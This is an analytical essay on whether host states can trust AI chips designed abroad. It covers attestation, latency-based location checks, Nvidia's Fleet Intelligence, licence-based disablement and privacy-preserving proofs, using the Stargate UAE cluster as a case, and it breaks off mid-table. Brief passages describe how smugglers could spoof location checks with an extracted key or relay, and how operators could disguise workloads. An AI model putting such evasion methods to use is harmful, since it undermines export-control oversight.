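# Host-state objections to foreign observation and foreign disablement of AI chips

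## The two objections and the technology behind them

AI chips are specialised processors used to train and run AI models. American firms design most of the advanced ones, but many of the data centres that house them are in other countries, whose governments have no authority over the designers. Those governments can object that a foreign party may be able to observe what the chips do, and that a foreign party may be able to stop them or withhold what they need to run. The two objections concern different technology, and addressing one can leave the other unresolved, though public argument often treats them as a single worry about sovereignty.

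One example is Stargate UAE, a cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) put its cost at $30 billion and its planned capacity at one gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due that year. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. Its partners include Nvidia, the Californian company that supplies the chips, as well as OpenAI, Oracle, Cisco and SoftBank. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced AI models.

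If ministries do their work on such a cluster, a report on what the chips are doing partly describes that work. The chips' location alone can also be sensitive. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map purporting to show the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, a location that was not public knowledge. Emirati officials have since considered putting the facilities that hold the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Chips that reported their position to a company abroad would weaken that protection.

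Disablement is a separate problem. Even if the same chips sent nothing abroad and the ministries' secrets were safe, someone in the United States could still decide to shut down the ministries' computers.

### Who can give orders to whom

The host state is the country where the chips are located, here the UAE. The vendor, here Nvidia, is the company that designs and supports the chips, and the vendor state is the country whose law binds that company, here the United States. The operator is the company or agency that runs the chips day to day. The verifier checks the reports that chips produce about themselves, and can be the vendor, the operator, a government or an outside firm.

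The US government can forbid Nvidia to ship chips to Abu Dhabi, but it cannot order an Emirati technician to unplug chips already there. The Emirati government can, because it has authority over the site, the power supply and the staff. It has no authority over Nvidia's engineers or the secret keys Nvidia uses to approve software for its chips, both of which fall under US authority.

The operator is an awkward case because it can be subject to the laws of both countries. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) announced in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* that G42 would build a five-gigawatt campus, with Stargate UAE as its first phase, and that several American companies would help operate it. The plan reserves the computing power for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, and the two governments are to work together on know-your-customer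 rules, the checks on who may rent it. An American cloud company at the site has to obey Emirati law in Abu Dhabi and American law at home. Washington could use that company to pursue some of what it might want to learn or stop, without touching the chips.

### Keys, firmware and attestation

Most of the relevant technology inside the chip began as ordinary computer security. Edgeless Systems, a security software company, explains that each of Nvidia's H100 chips leaves production with its own private key burned into its fuses. A private key is a secret number that the chip can use to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can verify a signature without learning the secret. Nvidia issues a certificate for each public key, confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

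The second element is control over firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and governs how it operates. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the process, called secure boot. As the chip starts, it checks its firmware for Nvidia's signature and runs only firmware that passes. Hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset. Nvidia dates firmware authentication on its data-centre chips to the Volta generation, well before the present disputes. Later generations added encrypted firmware and firmware revocation, which lets Nvidia withdraw its approval from older versions.

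These measures protect customers against tampering, but they also prevent the chip's owner or a host state from replacing Nvidia's firmware with their own. A signature shows who approved the code but does not reveal what the code does. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a security study of the mode that keeps data encrypted even from the machine's owner, is pieced together from fragmentary disclosures because only one component of the system, the kernel module, is open source. A government that suspects a hidden reporting channel or stop command therefore cannot settle the matter by reading the code. It has to trust Nvidia or pay for difficult reverse engineering that may still miss something.

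The third element is attestation, a signed report by which a chip proves its identity, firmware or activity to someone else. Nvidia (2025) defines it as a process in which a device proves its authenticity or identity to another entity in order to establish trust. It has four steps:

1. Measure. While starting up, the chip computes a hash of its firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if the firmware changes at all.
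2. Sign. The chip signs the fingerprint with its private key.
3. Send. Driver software on the server that holds the chip passes the signed report to a verifier.
4. Check. The verifier tests the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one that approved firmware ought to give.

The chip computes *m* = *H*(*F*), where *F* is the firmware and *H* is the hash function, and sends *m* with a signature *s*. The verifier accepts the report if *s* is a valid signature on *m* under the chip's public key, the certificate for that key is still valid, and *m* equals *m*\*, the reference value for approved firmware.

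Nvidia is involved in all of those conditions. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and Nvidia, describe Nvidia's remote attestation service. It receives the chip's report, fetches the reference values from a second Nvidia service, uses a third to check that the certificates are still valid, and returns a signed verdict. Choosing another company's verifier does not necessarily remove Nvidia from the process. If a customer uses Intel's attestation service to check an Intel processor and an Nvidia chip together, Intel checks the Intel processor and forwards the Nvidia chip's evidence to Nvidia.

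Attestation by itself only provides information, but it can control whether programs run if someone makes permission depend on the result. This already happens in the encrypted mode, where Nertney and Mandakolathur note that programs may run on the chip only after attestation succeeds. The requirement is meant to protect customers from loading secret data onto a chip that has been tampered with. But an operator that uses this mode and relies on Nvidia's online service needs a favourable answer from Nvidia before work can begin. A government could use the same four steps to impose its own conditions.

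### Watching and shutting out

Political scientists had separated these two powers before anyone applied them to AI chips. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that global economic networks grow unevenly because new members tend to join where many others already have, so traffic comes to run through a few hubs. A state with physical or legal authority over a hub can gather information from whatever passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe many. The state can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

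To gather information through a hub on its territory, or to exclude others from it, a state needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub to cooperate. It may have them for one purpose but not the other. Farrell and Newman compare two cases. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels, carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could make it hand over information and exclude a country's banks. On the internet, the United States could obtain information from the dominant companies without asking its allies, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut off from the network.

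Part of this applies easily to chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain concentrated in a few companies, with Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication and ASML among the makers of manufacturing equipment, mostly in countries allied with the United States. American export controls give the United States the legal means to use that concentration. Nvidia's attestation service is also a hub in the strict sense, since data centres worldwide may consult the same reference values.

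The fit is much worse for a chip that is already installed. A bank has to go back to SWIFT for every message it sends over the network, whereas a chip in Abu Dhabi can run without any of its computation passing through American territory. Neither effect follows merely from an American company having designed the chip. Somebody has to build a reporting duty or a permission requirement into the product or its terms of use. Buying chips looks more like what Farrell and Newman distinguish as bilateral dependence, an older and simpler kind of power in which one country needs a good from another and has no substitute supplier.

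The vendor state's position is now close to the reverse of the internet case. Washington has well-developed ways to block a sale but can see little of where the chips go afterwards, and O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale diversion to countries under export controls. Location verification, which checks that a chip is in or near its permitted location, appeals to American policymakers for this reason. For a host state, it gives the vendor state a means of observation that the sale alone did not.

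Researchers who favour using chips as an instrument of AI policy generally treat observation and disablement as separate powers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists privacy-preserving monitoring of workloads under "visibility" and remote enforcement through hardware under "enforcement". A third heading, "allocation", covers decisions about who gets computing power. Among the risks the paper lists, leaks of strategic and commercial information relate to the objection to observation, while concentration of power relates largely to the objection to disablement.

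The powers can occur in any combination. In the table, disablement means stopping or slowing installed chips on the decision of a party outside the host state.

| | Foreign disablement possible | Foreign disablement not possible |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign observation possible | A chip reports its location to the vendor, which can deactivate it if it turns up in a forbidden country. | A chip answers location checks, but nobody abroad can stop it. |
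| Foreign observation not possible | A chip sends nothing abroad, but stops unless it receives a fresh permission signed abroad. | A chip runs on an isolated network and needs no permission to continue. |

O'Gara and colleagues propose an arrangement that fits the top left cell. They suggest that reliable location reports could show where smuggled chips have gone and allow someone to deactivate them there, which might spare other countries from wider export controls. The bottom left cell is a problem for anyone who hopes better cryptography will satisfy host states, because the foreign party learns nothing about the work but keeps all of its power over the machine. Existing security products have a similar gap. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's encrypted mode does not address denial-of-service attacks, and they acknowledge that whoever controls the host machine can still cut the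 power to a chip whose data they cannot read.

### Switches, licences and supply

The complaint about being cut off covers at least three different things. Only a mechanism built into a product for remote disablement is properly called a kill switch. Somebody abroad has to decide to use it, and a command generally has to reach the chip. Disconnecting the data centre from outside networks closes the obvious route for such a command, but the host state still could not be sure what the next firmware update contained. Secure boot lets Nvidia, and nobody in the host state, decide which firmware the chip will accept. That is not itself a kill switch, but a vendor could use this control to install one later.

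An expiring licence lets a foreign party disable a chip without sending a command. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips with cryptographic mechanisms that allow them to operate only while they hold a valid licence. If the foreign party declines to renew the licence, the chip stops when the licence expires. Isolating the data centre does not prevent this, because an operator that refuses all outside contact cannot receive its next licence. The authoriser, the party whose key signs the licences, therefore controls whether the chips keep running. It might be a company, a government or some shared body.

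Ordinary dependence on supply and support requires no special mechanism. If Nvidia stopped serving a country, the chips already there could keep computing unless their software or terms of use required a regular response from abroad. The harm would build gradually as failed chips went unreplaced, security flaws went unpatched because only Nvidia can sign the patches, and competitors elsewhere moved to newer chips. Even this gradual loss may be enough to extract a concession from a government that has planned its economy around growing computing capacity.

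The Emirati case shows how much leverage (the power to win concessions by threatening to stop or withhold something) a vendor state can get from control over future deliveries alone. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for access to Nvidia chips and other advanced American technology. The US has since eased the terms. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that from July the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, could obtain advanced chips without an export licence. An export licence is a government's permission to ship goods, and is separate from any licence a chip might check for itself. Washington made the change with a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and a later administration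 could tighten the rules again without any access to the chips in Abu Dhabi.

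## What a foreign party can learn from AI chips

An AI chip can reveal much about its owner's activities without exposing any of the data it processes. This information includes, from roughly least to most sensitive, the chip's identity and firmware version, its location, the number of chips at a site, their power use and utilisation, and the kind of work they are doing. The main existing channel for much of this information is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software for its data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip it sells. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to stream data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

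### Identity and firmware

Attestation gives the verifier a chip's identity and a fingerprint of its firmware, but Fleet Intelligence collects more. The fields listed in Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* include each GPU's serial number and firmware version, the driver and operating system versions, the server's name, and its public and private network addresses. The operator sees these details on a dashboard, and Nvidia also holds them because it hosts the service.

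A vendor can compare a chip's serial number with its sales records. If a chip sold to one company turns up on a server registered to another, the vendor has evidence of resale or smuggling. A commercial rival would gain little from identity data, but an intelligence service could use the firmware versions, since older ones may contain known security flaws. According to the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, the service checks servers against Nvidia's database of such flaws. Its records can therefore show which machines still need a patch, along with their names and internal addresses, which would save an attacker much of the work of mapping a network. Identity data is the least sensitive of the five only in that it reveals little about how the host state uses its chips.

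### Location and the speed of light

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, the signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. The usual proposal is to time a message instead. O'Gara and colleagues describe an exchange between the chip and a landmark server, a computer whose position the verifier knows:

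1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, such as a fresh random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *T* milliseconds, the signal has had at most half that time to travel each way, so the distance *d* in kilometres satisfies

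*d* ≤ 200 × *T* / 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark.

This is a maximum because distance is only one cause of delay. Cables take detours, network equipment holds messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. Suppose a chip is 400 km from the landmark but the cable between them is 600 km long. The signal takes 6 milliseconds to travel there and back, and another 4 milliseconds of routing and signing would produce the same 10-millisecond reading. An operator can add delay to make a chip seem further away, but it cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Radio links can approach 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier that suspects one would have to allow for 1,500 km. Even a perfect measurement of distance would only place the chip somewhere on a circle around the landmark.

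Knowing a chip's maximum distance from a landmark is often enough to enforce export controls. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Hong Kong would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre to a landmark in Singapore, and a 10-millisecond reply rules Hong Kong out. A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Abu Dhabi is much less useful, because the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas is only about 350 km away and ruling it out would require a reply in under 3.5 milliseconds.

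Several landmarks give a better estimate, because the chip has to be where all their circles overlap. Landmarks close to the chip help most. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites Tech Times, which attributed a best-case accuracy figure of about 20 miles (32 km) to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A signal covers that distance and back in a third of a millisecond. A verifier with that accuracy could not reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. That accuracy would still have narrowed the search for Stargate UAE, whose position near an air base was not public, but it would not have given the coordinates.

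There is little evidence from real chips. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100s that used servers from Google's Cloud Run service as landmarks. This indicates that chips already on the market can be checked this way, and that a verifier can rent landmarks instead of building them. Transformer gives no distances or error margins, so its account does not show how well the method would work across many data centres or against an operator trying to cheat.

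Cost looks like a minor obstacle. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that a dedicated network would need 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Its researchers put the firmware update at less than $1 million. Cheating is the harder problem, because a valid signature proves only that somebody used the chip's key. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer near the landmark. That computer would then respond on time from the permitted country while the chip worked elsewhere.

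Whoever runs the landmark servers receives the readings, which could be the vendor, a government or a contractor. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require location checks, leaves the choice of technique open. The number and placement of landmarks matter a great deal to the host state, because one distant server can confirm that a chip is in the right part of the world, while a dozen nearby ones begin to show which site it is at.

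### Chip count, power and utilisation

A vendor knows how many chips it has sold to a country's companies, but it cannot tell from its sales how many ended up at one site or whether they work together. O'Gara and colleagues write that training an advanced model requires chips that exchange data at very high speed, and that leading developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s. A count for each site would therefore help a foreign analyst judge whether a country could train such a model itself or would mainly run models built elsewhere.

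Fleet Intelligence records the number of GPUs in each server and groups servers into "compute zones", which usually correspond to a physical site. Someone with an operator's complete records could add up the GPU counts. The total would be too low if the operator had enrolled only some of its servers.

Power and utilisation data show when chips are busy. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes graphs of utilisation, temperature and power consumption for each machine, and a default retention period of 365 days. Large training runs stand out in such data because they draw heavy power steadily for a long time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, equivalent to a constant load of about 150 kilowatts. Current training runs use far more. If a load like this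 began in March and stopped in June, a foreign analyst could guess that a run had finished and that a new model might soon follow.

The same records allow a rough estimate of the size of the run. Total computation is

*C* = *N* × *P* × *u* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *P* the peak speed of each, *u* the fraction of that peak they achieve and *t* the running time in seconds. Suppose a national champion, a company that its government backs to lead an industry, trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 60 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 60 days is about 5.2 million seconds. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak, the run comes to roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10²⁵.

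The analyst would have to guess *u*, because a utilisation graph shows how busy a chip is, not how close it comes to its peak speed. Guessing 20 per cent instead of 40 would halve the estimate, but it would still be accurate enough to distinguish a serious attempt at an advanced model from a university project. The analyst can work out the timing without knowing *u*.

A commercial rival could use the same graphs to assess a cloud company's business. Long idle periods suggest that the company has few customers and may have to cut its prices. If its chips are always fully used, it probably needs more soon, which would be useful for chip sellers to know.

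### The nature of the workload

Outsiders can make a good guess at a program's type without reading it. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. They used power consumption and network traffic for the whole cluster, and processor utilisation and memory bandwidth for individual machines. According to Nvidia (2026), its Fleet Intelligence software agent monitors power, utilisation, memory and network use. Nvidia presents this data as an aid to maintenance, but a classifier would need some of the same data.

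The 95 per cent figure comes from settings where nobody was trying to hide anything. Ansari notes that researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers against deliberate disguise, and that they do worse when a developer spreads a training run over several providers. An operator could also run irrelevant computations to obscure the pattern, though this would waste expensive chip time. Power readings alone are even weaker evidence, because a climate simulation can look much like AI training. No published study has measured how often they raise false alarms.

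H100s already contain counters that allow more detailed measurements, covering arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips. The counters exist for debugging, and Ansari considers them too easy to tamper with to serve as evidence against an operator determined to cheat. Tampering matters less to a spy, because an operator who does not suspect spying has no reason to falsify them.

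None of these signals shows what the work is about. A model that picks out tanks in satellite images and one that picks out crop disease could produce very similar readings. But an intelligence service rarely works from a single source. If it already knew that a cluster belonged to a defence ministry, learning that the ministry had started a three-month training run in the spring would be valuable even without the training data.

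### Can Fleet Intelligence command as well as observe?

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and made it generally available for free in May 2026. Its main selling point is that operators can find overheating or failing parts before they interrupt a job.

According to Nvidia, the agent also runs the company's remote attestation on GPUs, daily or whenever the operator asks. Only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support this check. Fleet Intelligence can still collect monitoring data from an H100, but without cryptographic proof of where the data came from.

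The service can store a city, latitude and longitude for each machine. Nvidia does not explain in its list of fields how the service obtains them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server telemetry and communications latency, which would make it similar to the timing method above. According to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, an operator can download an inventory that includes these locations and carries Nvidia's digital signature. An auditor can use the signature to confirm that nobody has altered the file since Nvidia signed it, but not that the locations were correct to begin with.

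Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, with no ability to change a GPU's configuration or operation, and says its GPUs contain no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking technology. Nvidia's *Usage* guide gives a command that operators can use to unenrol a server, after which the agent stops exporting data to Nvidia. It also describes a mode that writes the data to local files, for sites without a network connection. Nothing in the guide suggests that the GPUs stop working when reporting stops. Fleet Intelligence is therefore the main existing example of foreign observation without foreign disablement.

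Nvidia has also published the agent's source code, so a suspicious government can check what the program sends abroad. This partly addresses the earlier worry about closed firmware. But the government cannot check Nvidia's cloud service in the same way, and it cannot tell from the code who looks at the data after it arrives.

The software has become less optional. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that the announcement does not specify when the requirement starts, what happens to a company that refuses, or whether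 the agency will receive data outside audits.

Operators are likely to face pressure to adopt the tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia, who said his firm would adopt it if promising to do so helped win approval for GPUs. An operator in that position could still switch the agent off. Its existing chips would presumably keep running, but it might have trouble buying more.

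### How much of this is new to the foreign party?

A host government can object to the combined record of these readings without claiming that any single one is secret. A year of data on chip numbers, locations and activity could show when a national AI programme expanded, when it stalled and roughly how large its training runs were. An American company would hold that record under American law, and the host state would have no reliable way to find out whether US agencies had seen it. The same company would hold similar records for many other countries, which is the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman describe.

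Nvidia's November announcement also introduced a national-security team that will engage with the US intelligence community. The announcement does not connect the team with Fleet Intelligence data, but that is unlikely to reassure a defence ministry that plans for the worst.

The usual reply is that foreign companies already have much of this information. Ansari notes that cloud providers record the type of chips a customer uses, the hours, the power draw and the network traffic to bill customers, improve their service and detect fraud. A vendor that repairs or replaces a failed chip usually learns its serial number and something about the fault. Large sites are also hard to hide, since infrared imaging can detect the heat of an undeclared data centre.

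That reply is convincing when a ministry rents computing power from an American cloud company, as the plan for Abu Dhabi allows. The company already has to know which customer used which chips and for how long, so Fleet Intelligence would add little beyond giving Nvidia a copy of some of that information. The reply is much less convincing for a cluster that a government owns and runs in its own building. Ansari acknowledges that providers' records do not cover such sites. The operator there may contact the vendor only for an occasional repair and choose what to send, so a continuous feed would be a real change. For now, Nvidia's requirement covers only companies that rent out chips, so it would not apply to a ministry with its own cluster unless Nvidia extends it.

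## What privacy-preserving attestation hides and what it leaves in place

A government that refuses to send Nvidia a continuous feed from its own cluster might agree to answer one narrow question, such as whether every chip is inside permitted territory. Privacy-preserving attestation is designed to prove a stated fact while revealing as little else as possible. Some versions now run on AI chips with overhead that operators could accept, and they can address much of the objection to observation. They do far less to address the objection to disablement, because a vendor can stop serving a customer without knowing what the customer's chips are doing.

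### Proving a property instead of a configuration

Ordinary attestation gives the verifier an exact fingerprint of a machine's firmware. In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble objected to the same practice on personal computers because a content provider could use the fingerprint to refuse service to Linux users, and an attacker could use it to choose which weakness to exploit. Usually the verifier only needs to know whether the machine has some property, such as keeping programs from reading each other's data. Property-based attestation proves this without disclosing the machine's exact configuration.

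Chen, Landfermann and colleagues (2006), in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, worked out the details for a computer with a built-in security chip. On an AI chip the protocol would go as follows:

1. Certify. An outside certifier examines a firmware version and signs a certificate linking its fingerprint *m* to a property *P*, such as "contains no known security flaw".
2. Commit. The chip measures its firmware and computes *C* = *g*ᵐ × *h*ʳ mod *p*, where *g*, *h* and *p* are public numbers and *r* is random. *C* fixes *m* without revealing it, because every possible *m* would give the same *C* for some choice of *r*.
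3. Sign. The chip signs *C* together with a fresh number from the verifier, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. Prove. The operator's server proves that it holds a certificate for *P* covering the same *m* that the chip sealed inside *C*.

If the verifier accepts, it learns that the firmware has the property but not which version is running. Both sides have to trust the certifier. The operator also has to trust the software on its own server, which has access to *m* and could leak it.

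How much this hides depends on how many versions the certifier has approved. If only one version is approved for the H100, a result of "approved" reveals the version. Sadeghi and Stüble also warn that a verifier who can see the list of approved configurations can refuse any property whose list includes one it dislikes. They suggest keeping the list secret, but a host state would then find it harder to check that the certifier is being fair. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) discusses a similar list for software that a public agency uses to assess grant applications. It recommends that a regulator, a standards body or a consortium hold the list, because an agency that kept its own would have a conflict of interest.

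### Zero-knowledge proofs

The fourth step is a zero-knowledge proof. In such a proof the verifier becomes convinced that a statement about some secret is true and learns nothing else about the secret. The same idea can cover a whole AI computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the usual method:

1. The operator rewrites the computation as a very large set of equations.
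2. It commits to the model's weights and every intermediate value, so that it cannot change them later.
3. The verifier sends random challenges, and the operator answers them using the committed values.
4. If any equation is false, the operator will almost certainly fail a challenge.

A technique called sumcheck keeps the exchange short. Most of the work in an AI model is adding up long lists of products, and sumcheck tests a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds of questions. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

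In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier sees the commitment, the public result and the proof. The guarantee rests on mathematical assumptions, so the verifier does not have to trust a chip vendor. This makes zero-knowledge proofs attractive to a government that distrusts Nvidia, but the advantage applies only to claims about a computation. A chip's location is a physical fact, so proving it also requires an outside measurement.

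Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved a general limit of this kind. When a claim depends on answers from an outside source, such as a laboratory test, no zero-knowledge method works in every case. The verifier may have to question the source itself, and the question can reveal the secret. Having the source sign its answers removes this problem. For chips, the landmark servers could sign their timing measurements, and the operator could then prove that it holds an acceptable measurement for every chip without showing any of them. But Chiesa and colleagues point out that the signer sees the questions. A landmark server would still learn how long each reply took and the network address it came from, so the host state would want somebody other than the verifier to run it.

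### A checking program inside protected hardware

Protected hardware keeps part of a processor's memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. Nvidia's encrypted mode extends this protection to the AI chip. The two sides can use it as follows:

1. They agree on a short checking program and read its source code.
2. The operator loads the program into protected memory, and the hardware takes its fingerprint.
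3. The operator gives the program its private records, such as chip locations and firmware versions.
4. The program outputs "yes" or "no", and the hardware signs the answer together with the program's fingerprint.

The verifier sees only a one-word result and evidence that the agreed program produced it. But everyone has to trust the companies that made the processor and the AI chip.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. Operators can use it to prove that they trained a model on a particular dataset with particular settings, without handing over the model or the data. The signed report contains fingerprints instead of a yes or no, so a verifier could recognise the same model if it appeared again. Comparing the fingerprints inside the protected program and reporting only the result would remove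 that leak. The design does not protect against physical attacks on the hardware, which should worry the verifier more than the host state, since the host state has the machines.

### What the checks cost

The measurements below come from different machines and tasks, so only the large differences between them mean much. A token is a word or part of a word, and a forward pass is one run of text through a model.

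| System | What it checks | Measured cost | Hides the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, reported by Xia and colleagues | One forward pass of 2,048 tokens, 13-billion-parameter model | 803 seconds | Yes |
| VeriLoRA, reported by Xia and colleagues | One fine-tuning step, models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times the plain step | Yes |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens, 32-billion-parameter model | 92.5 seconds; 41 to 50 times the plain computation across its tests | No |
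| FlashProve | Windows of 1,024 tokens, 400-billion-parameter model | About 111 tokens per second on one H100 | Yes |
| PAL\*M | Training, fine-tuning or evaluation in protected hardware | Up to 5.6, 2.3 and 11 per cent extra time | Yes |

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a model's weights, so a national champion with a secret model could not use Sable as it stands. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes for comparison, hides the weights, but its default proof checks only the single token that follows each window.

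In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* still called the gap between zero-knowledge proofs and large language models substantial, and preferred protected hardware for the near term. FlashProve has narrowed that gap for running models, but at VeriLoRA's ratio, proving every step of a 60-day training run on the same machines would take more than 160 years. Xia and colleagues mention an audit that needs less computation, and the amount of work does not grow with the number of steps. It proves that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, but reveals little about how the operator trained the model.

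Protected hardware would add about three days to the same 60-day run if PAL\*M's 5.6 per cent overhead held at that scale, which is very uncertain. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured it on one H100 with GPT-2, a model of only 124 million parameters, and they leave training across many machines to future work. The 5.6 per cent also excludes the overhead of running Intel's protected mode, which their baseline already includes.

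A check on location and firmware need not require this much computation. For each chip, the operator would have to prove facts about some signatures and fingerprints, but not about the AI arithmetic that makes the other proofs so demanding to compute. Whether computation is an obstacle therefore depends largely on what the verifier chooses to check.

### Hiding which chip is speaking

An ordinary signature identifies the chip that made it, because each chip has its own key. Giving every chip the same key would hide which chip signed, but anyone who extracted the key from one chip could then impersonate any of them.

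With group signatures, a verifier learns that some chip in a group signed a message but not which one. A group manager gives each chip a separate signing key, and anyone can check the signatures with a single public key for the whole group. *Protecting Privacy in Federated Time Series Analysis* (2024) explains the method with medical devices, where the manufacturer could act as group manager and an ethics board could identify a device in cases of abuse. Who holds the power to identify devices would matter a great deal for AI chips, because if Nvidia held it, the company the host state is most worried about could still tell which chip had signed.

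Adding up data before anyone reads it can also hide the source. McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Penrose*, designed a way for a chip company to learn how customers use its GPUs without learning which customer did what. Two of the researchers work at Nvidia, one of them jointly with the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Each GPU encrypts its readings so that a separate server can add them up without decrypting them, using the relation

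Enc(*a*) × Enc(*b*) = Enc(*a* + *b*).

The chip company decrypts only the totals. The readings travel through Tor, a network that hides where messages come from. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs, the average slowdown was 0.045 per cent, and one server costing about $6,000 a year could handle the traffic.

Penrose shows that Nvidia could learn a lot about its chips in general while receiving much less information about each customer than Fleet Intelligence collects. It could not replace Fleet Intelligence for finding a failing part or a smuggled chip, since both tasks require information about individual machines. Its privacy also depends on the adding server's operator and the chip company not colluding. A host state would have reason to doubt this if both were American companies, because the US government could pressure both.

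### Why a privacy guarantee does not limit power

Zero knowledge has a precise definition. Let *x* be the public claim and *w* the operator's secret. A proof is zero-knowledge if, for every verifier, there is a procedure *S* that knows only *x* and can produce an imitation of the whole exchange:

*S*(*x*) ≈ View(*x*, *w*).

"View" means everything the verifier sees, and "≈" means nobody can feasibly tell apart what is on either side of it. Since someone without the secret could have written the same exchange, it can reveal nothing useful about the secret except that the claim is true.

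What the verifier does next is a separate function. Write its action as

*a* = π(*b*, *k*),

where *b* is the outcome (yes, no or silence) and *k* is everything else the verifier knows about the customer. The definition of zero knowledge limits what the exchange adds to *k*. It puts no limit on π. A vendor can stop sending firmware updates after a "no" or after silence, and it can also stop after a "yes" if its government wants a concession on something unrelated. The vendor could do all of this before the proof, and the proof takes none of it away.

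The definition also covers only true claims. An operator with one chip in the wrong country has no valid proof to send, so the verifier may see a failed proof or nothing at all. A broken cable, an outage at an online verification service, or a government's decision to stop cooperating can look the same. The cryptography does not determine how to treat a missing proof, so the verifier has to decide.

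Nvidia's encrypted mode already combines strong privacy with control over use, because it lets programs run only after attestation succeeds. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose privacy-preserving location checks and add that a chip could be designed not to run if it failed one. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish access from use, calling for rules on how third parties may access information and on how they may act on it. Cryptography can do much to limit what third parties learn, but limits on how they act on it have to come from elsewhere.

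### An example with 10,000 chips

Suppose a host state has 10,000 chips at three sites, and a vendor wants proof that all of them are in permitted territory and running approved firmware. Each chip has a location measurement signed by a landmark server and a certificate for its firmware. The operator combines these into one proof and sends it to the vendor every day.

To check a claim about all of an operator's chips, the vendor needs a list of them in advance. Without one, the operator could leave out chips it had resold or use one compliant chip to respond several times. The natural source for the list is the vendor's own sales records, so these proofs tend to rely on the vendor already knowing what it sold and to whom.

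| Stays hidden | The vendor still learns | The vendor can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
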